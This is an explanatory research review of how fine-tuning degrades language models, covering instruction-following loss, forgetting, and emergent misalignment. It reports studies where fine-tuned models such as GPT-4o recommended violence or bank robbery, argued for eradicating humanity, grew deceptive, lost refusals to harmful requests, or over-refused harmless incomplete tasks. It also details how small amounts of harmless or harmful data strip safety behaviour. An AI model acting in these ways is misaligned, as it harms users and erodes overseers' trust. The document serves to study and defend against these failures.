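*Retaining by Doing* offers a different explanation, based on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal distribution of answers, and reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. The usual expectation is that SFT should forget less, because its objective heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to answers that the ideal distribution contains. In a simulation with bell curves representing old knowledge and a new task, SFT did forget less when the model was a single curve, losing 0.64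 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. But when the model began with two curves, reinforcement learning could move one to the new task and leave the other in place, whereas SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. The second case is the closer analogy to a language model, which has many ways of answering. Reinforcement learning also began to forget once the new task was far enough away.

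### Differences between model families

The experiments so far used small models and narrow data. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested seven assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on 28 benchmarks. They trained the models on legal or medical material mixed with general data, using 60,000 examples for SFT and 126,000 preference pairs for DPO. About half of the examples and more than half of the pairs were general. The table gives relative changes after SFT on the legal mixture, so a 10% fall from a score of 80 is 8 points.

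| Behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Attempts at incomplete tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% | no marked fall |

Llama and Gemma shortened their answers by similar amounts, but Llama's instruction following fell almost five times as much. A model can evidently give much shorter answers and still do most of what a user asks. Shortening may do serious harm only when it is extreme, as when the median IFEval answer fell to 20 words, or when the model also stops following the requested form. Gemma's larger loss was in knowledge and skills, mostly in mathematics and programming.

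The last row shows that after SFT, Llama and Gemma more often refused harmless tasks with some information missing, especially in the smaller sizes. Some of this change may be an improvement, since declining an incomplete request can be reasonable. DPO, by contrast, reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in Llama and 1.1% in Qwen.

Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered the average score across capabilities by 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for SFT. Applying DPO after SFT also reduced Llama's loss of instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of the ability, although it could have relearned some of it from the 126,000 preference pairs.

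When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with an equally large general one, instruction following was slightly worse, while some other capabilities suffered less and others more. This suggests that specialised subject matter was not the main cause of the losses. Larger models were not consistently less prone to these losses. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages, so a stable IFEval score does not show that a model is otherwise unchanged.

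### Divergence from the original model

Instruction following can also weaken when a model is trained to answer from retrieved documents, where prompts are long and answers often brief. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of questions accompanied by web documents. The model's IFEval score fell from 71.9 to 45.1 with full fine-tuning and to 48.8 with LoRA, while MMLU fell by two points or less.

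Over ten epochs, the model's KL divergence from the original rose as its IFEval score fell. Quantities that change during training often move together, so this alone is weak evidence that divergence causes the decline. The SelfAug method tests this more directly by limiting the divergence. It penalises changes to the original model's next-token probabilities on the prompt, which includes the question and documents, but not on the answer. The IFEval score then fell only to 62.1, and the model did slightly better on CRAG than with LoRA alone. The reported figures are the best of five runs, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

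SelfAug recovered only a little over half of the lost score, but it helped more than the InstructReplay control, in which matching the original model on the new domain's answers barely improved IFEval. This may be because SelfAug matches the original model on the prompts, where the new training has no target of its own, and because long documents supply many more tokens to match. Penalising changes inside the network rather than in its output probabilities recovered almost nothing, with IFEval scores of 47 to 51.

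The loss grew with the length of the documents. The IFEval score was 58.2 after LoRA training on prompts of about 2,000 tokens and 50.3 after training on prompts of 8,000 tokens. Among Qwen models, IFEval fell by 12 points at 3 billion parameters, 34 at 14 billion and 31 at 72 billion, so the loss did not shrink steadily with model size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost only 5 points after the same training. In CapTrack, by contrast, Llama lost more than Qwen, so vulnerability depends on the combination of model and data.

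### Learning rates that follow the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, place the blame on large steps taken while the new data are still unfamiliar. They prove that one training step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the current batch of new data, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ constants that depend on the network. Their schedule, FINCH, therefore sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, up to a maximum. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles.

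They tested it by teaching two models facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors and the change in score, in points, on the general tests.

| Model and training | Accuracy on new facts | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 53.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.4 | −19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, low learning rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | −3.2 |
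| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 52.8% | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary SFT | 83.3% | −21.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, low learning rate | 69.5% | −6.2 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | 0.0 | −2.6 |

A uniformly low learning rate preserved instruction following mostly because the models learned less from the new training. Models trained with FINCH learned as much as those trained with ordinary SFT and lost little or no instruction following, so the timing of large steps matters as well as their size.

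The experiment is better evidence for the schedule than for the theory behind it. The bound is only an upper limit, and the proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step. The experiments used AdamW, whose steps depend much less on the size of the gradient. FINCH may work simply because it keeps early steps small until the model has adapted to the new task. Excluding surprising tokens did not work as a substitute. In Llama, a method that did this taught the model nothing about the authors and still lowered its IFEval score by 12.3 points.

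### When knowledge scores fall too

In the experiments by Prashant and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost twice as many points on MMLU as on IFEval. In the InstructReplay experiments, a model of the same family and size lost 33 to 43 points on IFEval and gained slightly on MMLU. Both teams used SFT to teach new facts, but the facts and training schedules differed, and neither study shows which difference mattered. Still, the results show that training on new facts can damage more than the manner of answering.

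An unchanged average can also hide lost knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so they count separately the questions that a model stops or starts answering correctly. They also correct for guessing. If a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, their formula attributes losses on 3% of the questions to guessing. Any further losses suggest real forgetting. Shi and colleagues report only averages for MMLU, so the change of 0.4 points could hide some forgotten facts.

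Using this count, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines, less than earlier research on repeated fine-tuning had suggested. They caution that when a model stops answering a question correctly, the knowledge may only have become harder to draw out. For instance, some models further pretrained on code answered a question about a US president and then kept writing code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

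## Experiments with false facts and bad advice

Training a model on wrong answers can also damage its answers to unrelated questions. Small models trained to contradict facts they had recently learned also forgot most of the unrelated facts they knew. Assistants fine-tuned on insecure code, or on bad advice in one subject, began to give malicious answers about other subjects. Researchers disagree about whether these assistants have lost part of their earlier training or have taken on a different character.

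### Facts that contradict earlier facts

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared adding facts to a model with replacing them. They trained GPT-2 small, an early base model, on 2,000 short statements of fact, such as a person's mother tongue. After further training on 1,000 new facts that did not contradict the first set, the model still reproduced about 93% of the original 2,000. They then trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new facts, and the share fell to 18%, even though the original facts were unrelated to these statements.

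The team also tried to limit the damage by changing only 8,000 of the network's neurons, and tested MEMIT, an existing method for editing facts inside a model. The table shows the share of original facts the model retained and the share of contradictions it learned.

| Method | 10 contradictions: old facts kept | 10 contradictions: learned | 1,000 contradictions: old facts kept | 1,000 contradictions: learned |
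|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7% | 100% | 18.2% | 99.1% |
| Neurons least used in earlier training | 90.9% | 2.0% | 21.8% | 28.3% |
| Neurons most relevant to the new data | 59.6% | 98.8% | 19.9% | 99.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 0% | 60.5% | 19.8% |

No method both learned 1,000 contradictions and kept most of the old facts. Clemente and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

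The log-odds account gives one reason to expect this. When a model has memorised one ending for a sentence, it gives every other ending almost no probability, but it spreads probability over many endings when the sentence is about an unfamiliar person.

However, the comparison is not fully controlled. The models that learned contradictions had been through an extra stage of training, and full fine-tuning needed twice as many epochs to teach contradictions as to teach new facts. The extra epochs can't fully explain the difference, because it also appeared in LoRA runs that used the same settings for both kinds of fact.

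Under full fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more harm than 1,000, although Clemente and colleagues write that fewer contradictions do less harm. Repeated training on any ten sentences might damage a small model. The study has no control with ten facts that contradict nothing, so it can't show how much of the harm came from contradiction.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to current assistants. The models were small, old and not instruction-tuned, and the facts were isolated sentences that they had only just memorised. Facts that appeared many times in pretraining may be more durable. Learning facts that contradict nothing can still do harm, since the assistants in the InstructReplay experiments became much worse at following instructions after learning such facts.

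### Insecure code and the teaching control

Fine-tuning on some kinds of wrong answers seems to make a model malicious as well as wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its replies recommended violence as a way to make money or argued for eradicating humanity. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and training on secure code did not produce it.

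In the most informative control, the assistant gave the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. In the original data, the assistant gives users dangerous code without warning them, which conflicts with what it was taught about serving users. The control removes this conflict because providing the flawed code helps the user.

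Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests, so emergent misalignment involves more than a loss of refusals.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o also wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it on 44 questions meant to draw out misaligned replies. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

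Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

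Partly wrong data was enough to cause misalignment. When the team mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The team trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader supplied only a score, with no bad text to imitate, yet the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", whereas the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

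To look for a cause inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the base model's activity while it processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o.

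Ten features were especially strong in producing misaligned replies. The strongest was active on text by morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature was more active in every misaligned model than in any of the aligned ones. It also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment.

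Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it is one way to lower the training loss on bad advice, and the character then affects other answers too. However, one character is probably too simple a description, because the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

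### Human-written answers and a quick recovery

The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, including ordinary, correct material. After 5 to 10 training steps, some models gave replies that were both incoherent and misaligned. One model trained on harmless Python functions gave misaligned replies 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. When the researchers excluded models that had become too incoherent, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned for every dataset.

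This seems to be a different effect. Flawed human data did little more damage than sound human data, and neither strongly activated the toxic persona feature. The damage shrank when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the answers, often with changes a reader would hardly notice. The experiments that trained models on their own answers also suggest that text unlike the model's own is disruptive even when its content is harmless.

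Reversing emergent misalignment took very little training. The team took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned replies almost disappeared, with one ambiguous case remaining. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned. But the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

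### Erosion or a different character

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code weakens a model's instruction tuning and lets the base model's behaviour return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the one trained on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a harmful reply that expressed a wish to kill dangerous people. This probability was similar for the base model and the one trained on insecure code, and much lower for the instruction-tuned model.

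He also recorded the models' internal activity as they processed insecure code, and measured it along the direction that separates the base model from the tuned one. The insecure-code model's activity resembled the tuned model's in the early layers, then moved towards the base model's in later layers. This is consistent with reversion, but measuring along one direction can't show whether the activity also moved in other directions, as it would if the model had taken on a new character.

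A third test used the teaching control. Giordani calculated the gradients that the two kinds of request produced for the same code and subtracted the mean. The two sets were then often unrelated or opposed, which he reads as evidence that the insecure-code data push against alignment. But the subtraction itself may have produced the opposition. If two gradients have values of 10 and 8 in the same direction, subtracting their mean of 9 leaves 1 and −1. If he took the mean over both datasets, this result shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, but not that they would train it in opposite directions.

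Both accounts accept that good behaviour declines, but they disagree about what replaces it.

| Account | Base models | Harmless but odd data | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Bad advice should have little effect, since there is no instruction tuning to lose | Can cause misalignment if the data conflict with the tuning | Should fall along with other good behaviour |
| A different character | Bad advice should still cause broad misalignment | Causes misalignment only if the data suggest a bad character | May fall or not, depending on the character |

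Experiments on models without safety training favour the second account. Betley and colleagues report in the *Nature* version of their study that emergent misalignment also arises in a base model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. At first, 7% of its replies were misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. With reinforcement learning, an o3-mini model without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version. Because these GPT-4o and o3-mini models were still trained assistants with other learned behaviours to lose, the results are evidence against loss of refusal training as the cause, but weaker evidence against erosion in general.

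The speed of recovery also fits a change of character better than erosion. Correct health advice doesn't cover violence or power, so a few dozen training steps on it seem unlikely to rebuild a broad set of lost safety habits. They could more easily make the usual assistant character dominant again. Erosion could still explain the recovery if the habits had only become slightly less probable than the alternatives.

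### Crude answers and odd tastes

Fine-tuning on odd but harmless data may also cause misalignment. In an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, "Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?", Jonathan Bostock reported that a model fine-tuned on only 200 scatological but harmless answers became misaligned on other questions. In another LessWrong post that month, Anders Cairns Woodruff reported a similar effect from training on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

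These results show that the training answers need not be false or dangerous, but they don't settle the dispute. Crude answers conflict with an instruction-tuned assistant's polite style, so erosion could explain the effect, but they also suggest a rude speaker, who might be expected to behave badly in other ways. It would help to check whether crude answers activate the toxic persona feature, which ordinary human-written data did not activate. Another experiment could have users ask for crude jokes, to test whether the vocabulary itself matters or only its use on people who didn't ask for it.

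*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), a large benchmark, does not settle the question because it lists both the crude and the aesthetic data but uses neither in its main experiments. Those experiments required datasets with at least 4,000 examples, which ruled out the crude answers. All but one of the chosen datasets also had good answers to the same questions as a control, which the aesthetic set lacks.

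### Refusals and other behaviour

The same benchmark does provide evidence about refusals. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open assistants on 13 datasets, including bad advice, insecure code and answers that flatter the user. They tested each model on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and excluded prompts on the subject of its training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

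$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

where $r$ is the rate of bad replies before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every scored reply became bad. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Change in refusal rate (points) | Dangerous content | Deception | All eight behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
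| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.1 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.5 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.9 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The two Gemma models became much more deceptive, but they refused slightly more often and their output of dangerous content barely increased. Simple erosion does not predict this combination, because it should weaken refusals too. The deception scores are easy to misread, since the models were already deceptive on 46% to 70% of these prompts before fine-tuning. For a model that started at 60%, a score of 0.43 means a rise to 77%.

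Ministral's results fit erosion better, because its dangerous replies increased greatly. Its refusal rate fell by only 6.3 points, but that figure is an average over all eight behaviours, and a safe reply that engages with the request doesn't count as a refusal. A model can therefore lose much of its caution with little change in its refusal rate. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so some of its decline may reflect generally poorer answers.

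The controls almost never caused emergent misalignment. Training on good answers to the same questions left the eight behaviours nearly unchanged on average, so further fine-tuning on these subjects was not enough to cause the effect. This does not rule out Giordani's account that bad answers in particular oppose the earlier tuning.

Kaplan's control runs and the benchmark also suggest that emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are separate processes that often occur together. The control runs showed that fine-tuning on correct medical advice can weaken refusals, whereas in the benchmark, fine-tuning on bad advice made some models more deceptive but left their refusals intact. However, the two studies used different models and tests.

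Several features of the benchmark limit these conclusions. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. They scored behaviour only on coherent replies, and the share of these fell by as much as 26.5 points. The results also depend on the questions. On the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study, the average misalignment rate after training on insecure code was 0.00, although the models had become more discriminatory on the larger test. Models with the same score on those eight questions often differed considerably in what they did wrong.

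### Which bad advice does the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether the most harmful answers do the most damage and whether they do so in every model, as we would expect if bad answers were simply evidence of a bad character. After they fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, 45% of its replies to the 44 questions used by Wang and colleagues were misaligned.

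They then estimated each example's influence by comparing two gradients, one for how training on the example would change the weights and one for the changes that would make misaligned replies more likely. This comparison resembles the kernel described earlier. To check the estimates, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each experiment with 12 random seeds.

Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The team also trained models on only a tenth of the data. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Even a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as the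 full set.

The advice that looked most harmful was not always the most damaging. Removing the fifth of the advice with the worst safety classifier scores did not significantly change the rate. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than using the gradients.

An example's loss also predicted little about emergent misalignment, which counts against the simplest version of the log-odds account. In the experiments with harmless data, by contrast, surprising answers with large gradients weakened refusals most. For emergent misalignment, the direction in which an example pushes the weights may matter more than how strongly it pushes them.

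Different models responded to different examples. The correlation between two models' influence rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. If bad advice activates a malicious character or erodes a model's earlier tuning, the examples that do so must vary from model to model.

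Paulo and colleagues point out that harmless versions of such data don't cause comparable misalignment, so additional fine-tuning can't be the whole cause. However, some of the difference between examples may come from how well they teach the narrow task, since training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad replies within the original subject, from about 95% to just under 80%.

### Harmful preferences in reward models

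A reward model is an unusual test of the idea of a character, because it only scores replies and doesn't write them. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer labelled as better. Their control used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer labelled as better.

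They tested the models on pairs of sound and harmful answers from eight areas of advice, including law, sport and relationships, and on the eight open-ended questions from the original emergent misalignment study. In the table, the margin is the average score of the sound answers minus that of the harmful ones in the advice test.

| Training | Prefers harmful advice | Prefers harmful reply to open-ended questions | Margin for sound advice |
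|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% | 37.1 |
| Politeness in medical answers | 9.5% | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical answers | 87.6% | 16.9% | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial answers | 97.6% | 36.9% | −3.6 |

The harmful preference spread to every area of advice, but much less to the open-ended questions. Overall performance on a standard test of reward models fell by only about 5 points. A model that has learned to prefer harmful financial advice may apply the same rule to legal advice, which is a smaller step than going from insecure code to violence.

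The politeness control shows that much of the change in these reward models came from training on a narrow preference of any kind. Training on politeness removed most of the margin between sound and harmful advice, and made the model's internal representations of the two almost as similar as harmful training did. But the control model still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs. Only training on harmful preferences made the models prefer harmful advice.

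This result partly resembles erosion, but the reversal goes beyond it. The spread also shows that a harmful preference can generalise in a model that never speaks as a character, although the model may still use features that a language model would use to portray one.

Language models trained on the same pairs changed less. The instruction-tuned Llama model initially gave the harmful answer the higher probability per token in 24.8% of pairs. That share rose to 54–56% after SFT on the harmful answers and to 67–71% after DPO. Puri and Prakash also had the fine-tuned language models write their own answers to the open-ended questions. After SFT, 1.2% to 8% of replies were misaligned. After DPO, none of the 800 replies were misaligned, even though DPO had moved Llama's preferences further towards harmful advice than SFT had.

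## What changes inside the model

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may have lost the ability to recognise them, or it may still recognise them and answer anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a model that no longer represents harm well needs more or better safety data, while one that merely fails to act on it needs the link between recognition and refusal repaired. Researchers have therefore examined the activity and weights of models that stopped refusing. Most of their evidence on harmless fine-tuning suggests that the models still recognise harmful requests, but several of the measurements are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

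### Recognising harm and acting on it

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each of the model's layers adds to it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* cites an earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so one can change without the other. In that work, harmfulness could be read from the hidden state at the last token of the request, and refusal from the hidden states after it.

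*DataShield* (2026) compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups, and a score for perceived harmfulness rose. A score for the tendency to comply also rose, starting in the middle layers. These results are consistent with recognition of harm becoming disconnected from refusal, but they are only correlational. Researchers can often read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use.

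Openly harmful data may change the model more. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. It also rotated the directions that represent harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. The representation clearly changed, but the rotated directions may still carry the same information, so this doesn't prove that the information was deleted.

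### Curvature in the last layers

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for disconnection. It argues that pretraining already gives a model representations of harmful content, and that safety training mainly teaches the model to connect them to refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, after which it answered none of the harmful test requests. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, it answered 59.6% of them.

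To find where the change took place, they used the Fisher information, the measure of curvature behind the fourth-power law. For each block of weights $b$, they estimated

$$\hat F_b = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i\,g_i^{\top},\qquad g_i=\nabla_{\theta_b}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful prompt and $y_i$ a refusal. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat F_b$, which they call sharpness, shows how strongly the probability of refusing responds to movement in the most sensitive direction. They calculated it from 100 harmful prompts and, for comparison, from 100 science questions with correct answers.

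Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers, so refusal depended on fewer directions. Safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, this sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in one of the last layer's output matrices, compared with 1.2 for science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route near the output.

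Part of this pattern follows from how this kind of sharpness is defined. In the log-odds example, as the probability $p$ of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.40, the gradient for a refusal grows from 0.01 to 0.6, and its square grows 3,600-fold. This kind of sharpness should therefore fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops, whatever the reason, so the rise may be a symptom of lost refusals. The location of the rise is more informative, because a change in $p$ alone would raise the sharpness in every layer, but it fell in the middle layers.

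### Reading hidden states and swapping them

Guo and colleagues next used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state after each layer, giving every word a score at that depth. They subtracted the highest score among compliance words from the highest among refusal words. In the safety-trained model, this margin became positive near the output. After the Alpaca training, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and further. The refusal signal seems to have remained but been outweighed by the compliance signal, though this too is only a correlation.

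For evidence of cause, they copied hidden states between the two models at the position where the reply begins. If $\bar m^{(\ell)}$ is the average margin after copying the state from layer $\ell$, the effect is

$$\text{Effect}(\ell)=\frac{\bar m^{(\ell)}-\bar m^{\text{receiver}}}{\bar m^{\text{donor}}-\bar m^{\text{receiver}}}.$$

An effect of 1 means the receiving model's refusal margin equals the donor's. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin, and copying in the other direction made the margin negative.

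The experiment is a real intervention, but this result was almost guaranteed. Only a rescaling and the output matrix follow the last layer, so a model given the donor's final state must produce nearly the donor's output. The smaller effect of copying earlier states is better evidence that fine-tuning changed the later processing. Even with an earlier state from the safety-trained model, the fine-tuned model's remaining layers turned the reply back towards compliance. This only suggests such a change, because those layers also read the states at the prompt's tokens, which the researchers had not replaced.

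### Data without conflicting outliers

He et al. traced the damage from harmless data to examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. If these outliers were the only cause, training on data without them should be safe. Guo et al. tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using the ranking from He et al. and the one from *Benign Samples Matter!*. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on each set.

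| Extra safety training beforehand | Least conflict, He's ranking | Least conflict, *Benign Samples Matter!* ranking | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

After fine-tuning on each set, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests. The researchers chose the data and retrained the model each time, so this is causal evidence that data without marked outliers can also weaken safety. Avoiding conflict still helped in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, so conflict affects how much safety the model loses. The safest-looking examples may also conflict with refusals in ways that neither ranking measures.

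The training was severe, which limits how far the result applies. It changed all the weights in 25 steps at a fairly high learning rate, and training on 100 random examples lowered the released model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. Some refusals may have disappeared because the training damaged the model more generally. Whether the model had learned to refuse through SFT or DPO made little difference, since the DPO version went from answering no harmful requests to answering 67.0% of them.

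### The first few tokens

After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful replies back to zero. Guo and colleagues achieved a partial recovery without further training by starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so the model's existing knowledge must have survived.

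However, starting a reply with a refusal phrase also works on models that never had safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". In pretraining text, compliance rarely follows an apology like this. If a fine-tuned model refuses again after being given a refusal phrase, this therefore shows that it can continue a refusal, which it could already do before any tuning.

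Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They compared tuned and base models token by token on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between them was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Fine-tuning undid the safety training at the same early tokens. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at those tokens, and the harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

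These measurements are correlations, so they also ran an intervention, in which a penalty held the opening tokens in place during fine-tuning. It multiplies the gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{tuned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the target token becomes more probable. Once the token is ten times as probable as before, $w_t$ is 0.02 with $\beta_t=2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 with $\beta_t=0.1$, the value after the fifth.

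With this penalty, training on the harmful examples raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. On a harmless dataset of chat summaries, the rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were almost as good. The opening tokens are therefore part of the cause, at least in this model. The penalty lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about four points, though ordinary fine-tuning had done little harm there.

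*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first tokens of a response. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so safety training changes little there. The proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but the measured probability of each was only around 0.5, which leaves the gradient at about half its maximum size. The explanation therefore probably accounts for only part of the concentration.

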